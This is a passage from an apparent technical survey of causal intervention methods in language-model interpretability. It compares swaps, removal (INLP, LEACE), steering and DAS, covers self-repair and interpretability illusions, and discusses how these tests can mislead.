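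Effects in different layers don't add up to 100%, because the same sentiment passes through one layer after another. If a review's sentiment reaches the final word only through a comma, copying either the adjective's state in an early layer or the comma's state in a middle layer has the full effect. The two layers handle different stages of the same process, so neither is the only place where the model uses sentiment.

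Positions in the same layer can also be redundant. Suppose the adjective and the comma both send sentiment to the final word, and either is enough to make the model write "great". The answer then becomes "terrible" only when both are changed, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the model uses neither.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found that removing a direction in either the early or the late layers of Emu3, a model trained on images and text, hurt much the same reasoning tasks. The early and late layers might hold two copies of the information or form two stages of one path, and these two arrangements can be hard to tell apart.

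Changing two sites separately and then together helps show whether they are stages of a single path or backups for each other. Changing both has about the same effect as changing either one if they are stages, but a much larger effect than the separate results would suggest if they are backups. In the six additional models, phrases and punctuation look more like backups, although changing either one alone also had a clear effect.

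## When the output does not flip: removal, steering and whole-state copying

If a swap along the sentiment direction leaves the model's answer unchanged, the model may not use sentiment at that site. But the same result has at least five other possible causes:

- The swap moved the logit difference, but not far enough to change its sign.
- The direction classifies reviews well but has little effect on the output.
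- Sentiment varies along several directions at that site, and no single one carries much of the effect.
- Other positions hold copies of the sentiment, which the swap left as they were.
- Later parts of the model compensate for the change.

The first is easy to check with the logit difference, which revealed such partial effects in the Treebank swaps.

Copying the whole state at the same site can change the output even when changing a single direction doesn't. If copying has no effect either, the model may not use the site, may hold copies of the sentiment information elsewhere, or may compensate for the change in later layers. Telling these apart requires changing several sites at once.

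### Compensation by later components

McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model one at a time while it recalled facts. Another attention layer then increased its effect and made up for part of the loss. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also compensated by lowering it less once that answer had become weaker.

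Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of "terrible", and a later MLP subtracts 0.5 because "terrible" has the highest logit. If the head is removed, the MLP no longer subtracts 0.5, so the logit falls by only 1.5. An experiment that measures the final logit therefore underestimates the head's contribution in the intact model.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. It found compensation in many later layers of several models, but the effect was imperfect, noisy and different in size from head to head. Part of the compensation came from layer normalisation, which rescales each state to a standard size. Removing one component makes the state smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

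Backup components are hard to find because they do little while the main ones work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backups among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must name one of two people. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one alone hardly separated the backups from the rest, with a score of 0.60 where chance is 0.50. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance had grown, raised the score to 0.94.

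All of these experiments removed whole heads or layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also compensate for changes to a single feature. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that most such research looks for compensating parts only after a deletion. A sentiment swap instead supplies a normal value of the opposite sentiment, so backups that respond to a missing signal may not react. MLPs that weaken the leading answer could still shrink the effect.

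### Necessary and sufficient

A swap tests sufficiency: whether changing only the projection, with everything else at the site held fixed, is enough to change the output. Removal tests necessity: whether the model can still match the reviewer's opinion without the information. If two positions hold copies of the same information, the model may use both even though neither is necessary on its own.

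The two tests also have different maximum flip rates. A perfect swap would reverse every answer, while a perfect removal would leave about half of the answers correct on a balanced set, because the model could no longer tell favourable reviews from hostile ones.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the truth probe's entire direction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 18.1% of the model's answers flipped, compared with 0.7% for random features. If "True" and "False" were about equally common, removal could have flipped at most around 50% of the answers, so the direction accounts for more than 18.1% of the possible effect.

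### Removal by repeated projection

The simplest removal sets the state's projection on a direction d to zero:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

Removing a probe direction often leaves the property readable. In the earlier example with three numbers, the model computed z = 3h₂ + h₃, a typical hostile review had the state (−4, −1, 0), and the ideal probe relied mostly on the first number. Removing the probe direction changes that state to about (0.05, −0.75, 0) and z from −3 to −2.24. A new probe trained on the altered states would still classify 77% of reviews correctly. The model's accuracy would fall only from 84% to 77%, although its output depends entirely on information about sentiment. A small effect from removing a probe direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need the property.

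Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with this by repeating the step, in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states.
2. Remove the directions that this classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered states, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

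In the example, a second round would remove what the first left behind, and z would be 0 for every review.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what information BERT needs to predict words. BERT is a Google model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's final states, which have 768 numbers each, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed. In the results below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

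| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
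| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions, so BERT evidently doesn't need the phrase boundaries encoded at that layer to reproduce a visible word. It did make slight use of them when Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training. Removing phrase starts and ends then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points.

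The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing of the state, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Another control suggests that the removal destroyed more than the property itself. Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output step, which should restore accuracy if only the property was missing. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but reached only 74% for grammatical relations.

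They also removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from a single earlier layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. With the word visible, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only about 6 to 13 percentage points. INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can use, and later layers can apparently turn some of what remains back into a linear form. So if removing sentiment at one layer doesn't change the output, later layers may have restored the sentiment information.

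### Removing less with LEACE

INLP removes so many directions because each classifier finds only part of the information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that this repeated removal is unnecessary. Some linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average states, so making the averages equal is enough.

Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), does this with the smallest possible average change to the states. It first rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes the part that correlates with the label, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, such as sentiment, this reduces to

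h′ = h − [p·(h − a) / (p·m)] m

where a is the average of all states, m is the average positive state minus the average negative one, and p is the weight vector of the best linear probe. LEACE thus measures sentiment along the probe's direction but subtracts along the mean difference. In the three-number example, both typical reviews end up at (0, 0, 0), and a new probe can only guess. The example needs one subtraction where INLP needs two rounds.

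Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. The largest drop, which indicates where BERT relies most on the tags, came at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest drop at layer 11 using INLP, but only after subtracting the damage caused by removing random dimensions.

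Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer re-ran the test on BERT's final states in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). The table gives word accuracy, which was again 94% before removal.

| Property removed | INLP | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
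| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random removal now did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. LEACE passed this control every time, but its effects were much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's performance by 7 percentage points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes one direction per class based on the class averages, also passed.

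To stop later layers from restoring a property, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, fitting each erasure on states that the earlier erasures had already changed. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older method raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing tokens by frequency alone. The choice of removal method can more than double the apparent importance of a property.

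To ablate sentiment in every layer, Tigges and colleagues removed only a direction trained on the output, so a new probe might still have found sentiment in the remaining activations.

### Damage to other properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on other properties even when the target property alone would allow perfect classification. Removing the probe's direction then damages those other properties, and that damage may explain a change in the output.

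For example, suppose two numbers represent each review. The first is the film's genre, positive for family films and negative for horror, and the second is the reviewer's sentiment. The reviews are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The second number alone classifies their sentiment perfectly, with a margin of 1 between the boundary and the closest reviews. A probe along (1, 1)/√2 also classifies them perfectly, but with a margin of 1.41. Many training methods favour a wide margin, so they would produce the probe that mixes genre with sentiment.

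Removing that direction moves the review (1, 1) to (0, 0). If the model's output depends only on genre, the removal erases the information that determines the output, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using sentiment. Removing random directions would not reveal the error, because random directions rarely coincide with genre.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that could not have learned to use the property being removed. One classifier judged the sentiment of tweets and was trained only on tweets with the same label for the author's race. They then used INLP to remove race from its states. When race and sentiment were correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell below 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

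Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On an artificial dataset, a classifier that had ignored sentence length began to depend on it partway through the removal. Changing the length then shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

The objection is strongest for methods that remove a trained probe's direction. In the genre example, the average positive review is (0, 2) and the average negative one is (0, −2). Methods such as LEACE, which subtract along the difference between these averages, leave genre unchanged only because the four kinds of review are equally common. If most of the positive reviews were about family films, the averages would differ in genre too, and LEACE would remove some genre information. A removal test for sentiment therefore needs balanced data, as a probe does.

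### Removing a value or replacing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that these problems mainly affect removal, and that replacing a property's value with its opposite works better. They compared six methods on BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". They tried to change whether the subject ("boy") counts as singular or plural without affecting the grammatical number of the other noun ("keys").

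Separate probes measured the altered states. Completeness is how close the probe for the subject's number comes to its target, which is 100% for the opposite value after a replacement and 50% after a removal. Selectivity here is how little the reading for the other noun changes, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity for probes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S). The table gives each method's most reliable setting in the last layer.

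| Method | Intended change | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Opposite value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Opposite value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Opposite value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Opposite value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

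AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves the state across each classifier's decision boundary instead of removing the classifiers' directions. The three non-linear methods alter the state until a small neural network classifies it as having the opposite value. They were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. If sentiment behaves similarly, a swap along one direction in an early or middle layer may have no effect because the change is linear.

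The comparison makes removal look worse than it should. A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe's predicted probabilities were, on average, about 33 percentage points away from 50%. The formula treats confidence in the wrong value the same as confidence in the right one, so a probe that guessed confidently after a complete removal would still give a low score. Canby and colleagues partly acknowledge this. Their probes never saw states without grammatical number during training, since every English noun has one. A sentiment probe, however, could be trained on the states of neutral reviews.

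The behavioural results also favour replacement for a reason unrelated to its quality. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero in most settings. Even a perfect removal could not do this, because a model that doesn't know the subject's number still picks the right verb form some of the time. AlterRep's selectivity is better evidence for replacement, because it was close to that of the removal methods even though AlterRep changed the reading completely.

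The swap test differs from all six methods because it uses a value from a real text instead of an edit whose size the researcher chooses. It is most similar to AlterRep, so the result gives some reason to trust a swap more than removal, at least in late layers.

### Steering and the size of the push

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the state h, giving h′ = h + αd, where the researcher chooses α. Raising α can rule out the possibility that the output did not flip because a swap was too small. But a large enough α can change the output even along a direction the model does not normally use.

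The effect of a swap is roughly the output's sensitivity along d times the difference between the two reviews along d. Steering replaces that difference with α, so it can change the output even if the reviews don't differ along d. In the three-number example, the third number is 0 in every review, so it carries no information about sentiment, but adding 4 to it still raises z from −3 to +1.

The difference between real reviews is a natural scale for α. In the example, the two typical reviews are 8.11 apart along the ideal probe direction, but flipping the hostile one takes a push of about 16, roughly twice that difference. Reporting only that steering worked would omit this. In a real network, a push that large can also change attention weights, and it makes layer normalisation shrink everything else in the state.

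A null result also depends on the size of the push. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe read a true-or-false fact from a model's states perfectly. Steering along a probe direction did not consistently change how often the model answered truthfully, but the pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of the state. Comparing the pushes with the distance between true and false cases along that direction would show whether they were small.

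Steering can also change the output by damaging other information the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a model's medical errors by pushing its states along a direction associated with wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 12.1 percentage points, probably because the task depends on the same part of the state.

A 2026 proposal for safety probes, which monitor a model for behaviours such as refusal or flattery, added a necessity check because steering alone is a weak test. The researcher first confirms that a direction detects the behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour, then removes the direction at every token. The direction fails the check if the behaviour doesn't become less common. In tests on several open models, steering changed the behaviour every time, but removing the direction often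 did not reduce it.

This is a useful safeguard against directions that work only when pushed hard, but it is not quite a test of necessity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction shows only whether the model is fragile to losing that direction, because other directions may still carry the property. The remedy is to train a new probe after the removal. If the new probe succeeds, the property is still available, so any drop in performance, or lack of one, does not show whether the model needs the property.

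*Refit the Probe* also uses a stronger control than ordinary random directions, removing random directions along which the states vary about as much as they do along the probe direction (within 20%). Removing these lowered performance by at most 0.4% in all 32 comparisons, so the amount of variation removed does not explain the cases where removing the probe direction did harm.

The new probe has to be tested on new data. In the medical study, removing three directions lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the examples used to find them. On other examples, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so the directions mostly reflected peculiarities of the first set.

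### Causal Tongue-Tie, where the tests disagree

Ding and Zhang ran a removal, a swap and a whole-state copy on Qwen2.5-7B, and the results of the three tests seem to conflict. The probe on this model was far more accurate than the model's own answers to questions that contradict common sense. The same gap appeared across eight models with up to 72 billion parameters. Probes identified the right answer at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave it only 35% to 53% of the time.

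To find a direction, they paired each question with a version that swaps cause and effect, and took the direction that accounts for most of the differences between the paired states. They then intervened at layer 27.

| Test | Texts | Result | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 30 commonsense pairs | Difference between paired outputs fell by 96.3% | Nonsense direction: fell by 31.7%; random: rose by 0.7% |
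| Swap | 80 questions against common sense | Accuracy went from 50.0% to 51.2% | Nonsense direction: 51.2%; random: 50.0% |
| Whole-state copy | 42 of these answered wrongly | 24 corrected (57%) | State from a random question: 13 corrected (31%) |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction, but changing it alone is not enough to control the answer. This is possible, since a direction can contribute to an output without determining it. But the three tests differ in so many ways that their results may not conflict.

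The swap was small and probably tested the wrong contrast. Ding and Zhang describe an ordinary swap, in which the new value comes from the paired prompt. In the results they report, however, they set every question's projection to the average for commonsense questions, which was only about half a standard deviation from the average for the other questions. Both groups contain some questions whose right answer is "Yes" and some whose right answer is "No", so moving from one average to the other doesn't reverse the answer that the state encodes.

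Ding and Zhang also pushed the projection two standard deviations beyond the commonsense average, and accuracy was 48.7%. This rules out some effects of size, but every question again received the same value, so the same problem remains. With 80 questions, the test could not reliably detect changes of less than about 10 percentage points. They call the result a null with limited statistical power.

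Removal looks more decisive partly because they scored it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and registers changes too small to alter an answer. For small differences, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in logits, so a 96% fall in divergence corresponds to a smaller but still large fall of about 80% in the logit difference. But they had chosen the direction because the paired states differ most along it, so removing it close to the output would inevitably make the two outputs more alike.

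This difference may not have been mainly about the right answer, because erasing the label with LEACE reduced the divergence by only 21.6%. The direction may also carry other differences between the paired prompts, such as the order in which they mention cause and effect. Alternatively, LEACE may have had too few examples to erase the label properly.

The 57% for whole-state copying is the weakest of the three results. All 42 answers were wrong to begin with, so changing an answer could only raise the score. This helps explain why even copying a random question's state corrected 31%. Layer 27 is also so close to the output that the 57% may just be the share of questions whose partner happened to have the right answer.

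Changing the form of the question had a much larger effect than any intervention. When the model chose between two options, A and B, that stated the causal link in opposite directions, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Option A appears to have been correct every time, so the model could have scored this well by always answering "A". Alternatively, it may use the information under one prompt but not another.

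A fairer comparison would run the removal, the swap and the whole-state copy on the same questions in a middle layer and measure the logit difference for each. The swap would take each new value from a paired question with the opposite answer. If only the whole-state copy reversed the answers, training DAS at the same site could show whether some other direction does better.

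## When the output flips for the wrong reason

A swap along a sentiment direction can also flip the output without showing how the model normally uses sentiment. The swap may create a state that no real text produces, and later layers can respond to it through mechanisms they don't use for ordinary reviews.

### Two irrelevant numbers that flip the answer together

In the three-number example, z = 3h₂ + h₃, and the typical hostile and favourable reviews have the states (−4, −1, 0) and (4, 1, 0). Replacing only the first number in the hostile state with its favourable value leaves z at −3, because z doesn't depend on that number. Replacing only the third also leaves z at −3, because that number affects z but is 0 in every review.

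Swapping along (1, 0, 1)/√2, a direction that mixes the first and third numbers, flips the output. The two states are 8/√2 apart along this direction, so the swap adds (4, 0, 4) to the hostile state and turns it into (0, −1, 4). This raises z to 3 × (−1) + 4 = +1. But the swap leaves the second number at its hostile value, and real reviews affect z only through that number.

The output flips because the swap ties the first and third numbers together. The difference between the reviews in the first number determines how far the swap moves the state, and that movement also changes the third number, which no review changes. In the formula for the effect, (w·d)(d·Δ), the first number supplies d·Δ and the third supplies w·d.

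Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They call a direction like the first number "causally disconnected" and one like the third "dormant". Patching along a direction that mixes the two at an angle α moves the state along the dormant direction by cos α sin α times the difference along the disconnected direction. This movement is largest at 45°, so an equal mixture produces the strongest illusion. In the example, the movement is 8 × ½ = 4.

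### A direction that does more than its whole layer

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small, with sentences that introduce Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the model uses the order in which the two names first appear to predict it. The researchers swapped only this order information, which should change the output to "John".

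They trained DAS directions at two sites in layer 8, both at the last word. One site was the residual stream after the layer. The other was inside the layer's MLP, which computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 perpendicular directions among the hidden numbers therefore have no effect on anything later, so the researchers could split the direction trained in the MLP into a part that the matrix maps to zero and a part that changes the MLP's output.

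The residual stream has no such split, because the later components together respond to every direction in it. The researchers instead used the 192 dimensions that affect where three important attention heads attend to find the name.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
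| MLP: only the part passed on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: only the ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part affecting the three heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% makes the two names equally likely on average, and a complete reversal would be 200%. Copying the MLP's whole hidden state made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while copying just one direction within that state removed almost half of that name's lead. Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. The two parts had similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

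Memorised training examples do not explain the result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. The researchers also searched for a direction with the MLP's weights replaced by random ones, then added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more. The existence of such a direction therefore depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything the MLP has learned.

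In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part of the trained direction that the three heads ignore made little difference. The trained direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the heads' attention is most sensitive. The researchers concluded that the trained direction was faithful to the model's computation, and recommended training directions in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP.

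### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. Their counterexample is a small network from Makelov et al.'s paper that copies its input x. Its hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third value carries x to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is a good direction. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is illusory but works equally well.

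Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap using this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the good direction fails the test. But their calculation uses the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. A swap along a direction needs a vector of length one, and they acknowledge that the original code rescales it. Rescaling restores the full effect, rather than shrinking it further as they write, because the direction is then (0, 2, 1)/√5 and the swap changes the output by exactly the difference between the two inputs' outputs.

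This lets the good direction pass the test, but the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, passes too. Because the small network has a single output, removing what the output ignores turns both directions into (0, 2, 1)/√5. The test is therefore uninformative for this network, though it can be informative for an MLP, where 768 dimensions remain after the removal.

Removing only the first number would separate the two directions, but that result depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the small network's coordinates makes the illusory direction carry the input and turns two other directions into the disconnected and dormant pair. They reply that real models have natural boundaries between attention heads and MLPs, and that a similar rotation would have to mix numbers from different components.

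Wu and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a faithful direction can contain a large ignored part, because the inputs may vary along that part. In the three-number example, the mean difference lies mostly along the ignored first number, and swapping along that difference reproduces the favourable review's state exactly. An ignored part is suspicious only if the effect depends on combining it with a change that the inputs never make.

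Their other objections are about the experiments. They regard a direction that changes only 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find anything, and warn that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task was about 3.3, which makes the right name 27 times as likely as the wrong one. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces that ratio to about 6, which is a large effect even though the top answer rarely changes.

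The objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" would lead to "Rome" instead of "Paris", and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may fit only that pair. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores facts, whether or not it counts as an illusion.

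When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the directions they found in the residual stream changed about 70% of the answers and those in the MLP changed 4%, close to the original results. They agree that the MLP contains hardly any usable information about the order of the names. The remaining disagreement is partly about terms. Wu and colleagues see effects like the MLP's as facts about distributed representations, and would welcome well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure.

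Makelov and colleagues also consider that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They find it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and the experiment with random weights supports this view. On either interpretation, the single direction makes the MLP's contribution look larger than it is when the model processes a real sentence.

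### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to measure the exaggeration without settling what to call it. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself produces at a site. They count any effect beyond that as excess.

An excess is possible because the effects of perpendicular directions, which add up to the whole-state effect to first order, can be negative. In the three-number example, the sum is exact:

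| Direction | Change in z |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | +6 |
| Sum, equal to the whole-state effect | +6 |

Swapping the first and last directions in the table together changes z by 10, more than copying the whole state does, because the swap leaves out the direction that changes z by 4 in the opposite direction. In general, a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the combined effect of the remaining parts is negative. The larger effect is not evidence that the part isolates sentiment better.

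How far one direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between w, the output's sensitivity to the state, and Δ, the difference between the two states. A direction d at an angle φ from Δ towards w has the effect

(w·d)(d·Δ) = |w| |Δ| cos(θ − φ) cos φ

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the vectors. Copying the whole state has the effect |w| |Δ| cos θ. The effect of a swap is largest halfway between the two vectors, at φ = θ/2, and dividing it by the whole-state effect gives

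largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 if w and Δ point the same way, 1.5 if the angle between them is 60°, 3.4 at 80° and 6.2 at 85°. At 90° the whole-state effect is zero, but the best direction still has an effect of ½ |w| |Δ|. If the inputs never move the state along w, this is the extreme case that Makelov and colleagues describe.

In the three-number example, θ is 76.7° and the ratio is 2.7. The direction halfway between w and Δ is about (0.62, 0.76, 0.20). A swap along it changes the hostile state to (0, 3.9, 1.3) and raises z from −3 to +13. The whole difference between the reviews accounts for a rise of only 6, to the favourable review's +3. A training method that rewards ever larger effects would still converge on the halfway direction.

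The formula applies only if all pairs share the same direction of w or the same direction of Δ. The first condition nearly holds for tasks with two fixed answers at the final state, which determines the next word's logits. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at that state in thirteen models. Using the angle alone, they predicted the largest effect of any single direction with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

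DAS usually trains on cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the source answer becomes more probable. At the final state, the resulting directions had a median effect of 1.6 to 3.0 times the total effect, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced this loss with one that penalises any deviation from the total effect, the directions' effect was typically within 3% of the total effect. The models and starting directions were the same, so the excess came from the training objective.

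### The verb in the movie review

The final state is a special case because the output is computed from it alone. In the middle of the network, the excess can be much larger relative to what a site contributes. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for prompts like "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", copying the whole state at the verb after layer 10 had 0.09 times the total effect, while swapping along a DAS direction at the same site had 0.86 times.

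Most of the gap comes from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the effect of the DAS direction fell from 0.86 to 0.09. The direction had worked mainly by making later words attend more to the verb.

Swapping along a trained direction d can raise an attention head's score for the verb even when copying the verb's whole state would not. If a is the gradient of that score with respect to the verb's state and Δ is the difference between the two states, copying the whole state changes the score by about a·Δ. The swap changes it by about (a·d)(d·Δ), which can be positive even if a·Δ is zero. The head turns these scores into attention weights, so if the verb receives 1% of the attention, raising its score by 4.6 brings it to about 50%.

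The 0.86 is also an average of very unequal effects. In the first of three training runs, the direction raised attention to the verb when the source review was negative but lowered it when the source was positive. With a positive source, the swap had only 0.03 times the total effect. If that run is typical, swaps with a negative source must have averaged about 1.7 times the total effect. Running each pair both ways would therefore have raised suspicion even without the whole-state comparison.

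Excesses like this were common in the six small models that the researchers mapped. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, though the median excess at those sites was only 0.14 times the total effect. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were tiny (median 0.04). Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total whole-state effect.

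These results weaken the advice to train directions in the residual stream, since all the sites were in that stream. Makelov and colleagues gave that advice partly because everything the model computes at a position passes through the residual stream there. But later layers use many states besides the one at a verb, and swapping that state can change how much weight the verb gets relative to the others.

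### What the corrected CausalGym scores show

The objective also matters when researchers rank methods by the size of their effects. In the published scores for CausalGym, a grammar benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching, and it was ahead in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. Arora and colleagues, who created the benchmark, credited DAS with finding the features that most influence the output.

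After correcting the token-position error, Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the 19 affected tasks on the five smallest Pythia models. The table gives the range of the median scores across the five models, as multiples of the score for whole-state patching.

| Method | Uses the model's output | Score relative to whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | No | 0.96–0.98 |
| Linear probes | No | 0.96–1.00 |
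| Principal component and k-means | No | 0.12–0.36 |
| DAS | Yes | 1.9–3.7 |

The probes and the mean difference come close to the whole-state effect without using the output, as we would expect if every pair changes the state along nearly the same line. The principal component and k-means probably score lower because these sentences often vary most in something other than the grammatical feature.

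DAS, the only method that consistently exceeds whole-state patching, is the one trained to produce large effects. CausalGym's control also suggests that this training explains the advantage. The control subtracts each method's score on a version of the task with arbitrary labels, which a direction can also be trained to produce. After this subtraction, DAS no longer beat whole-state patching on the typical task, except in the two smallest of nine models.

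Used alone, DAS can also make a model appear to rely on a word at layers where it no longer does. In the Pythia-1B task where "No" at the start of a sentence permits "any" later, whole-state patching at the first word had almost no effect from layer 6 onward. In layers 6 to 8, DAS directions at that word still had 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, and holding attention fixed removed at least 97% of that effect.

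For sentiment, a successful swap along a probe direction is therefore more convincing in one respect than one along a DAS direction. The probe isn't trained to change the output, so it has no tendency to include dormant directions that happen to affect the output. A probe trained without a penalty on its weights might include some by chance, but chance weights are as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

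The results also make it unclear why DAS flipped about three times as many answers as the probe on real film-review phrases. DAS may have found sentiment information that the probe missed, or it may have learned to push the output harder. Its effect there was only 47% of the total effect, but an effect below 100% can still be partly artificial.

### States that no text produces

The state (0, −1, 4) from the first example would be easy to recognise as artificial, because its first number is eight standard deviations from the average of either class and its third number is 4, while every review has 0 there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions routinely produce unnatural states.

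Copying part of one natural state into another can produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates eventually leads outside nearly any shape, except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such departures in language models for mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and a variant of DAS.

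Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it does not change the output of later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive, or if it changes the model's behaviour in situations that the experiment did not test. In the state (0, −1, 4), the unusual first number is harmless, but the unusual third number produces the flip.

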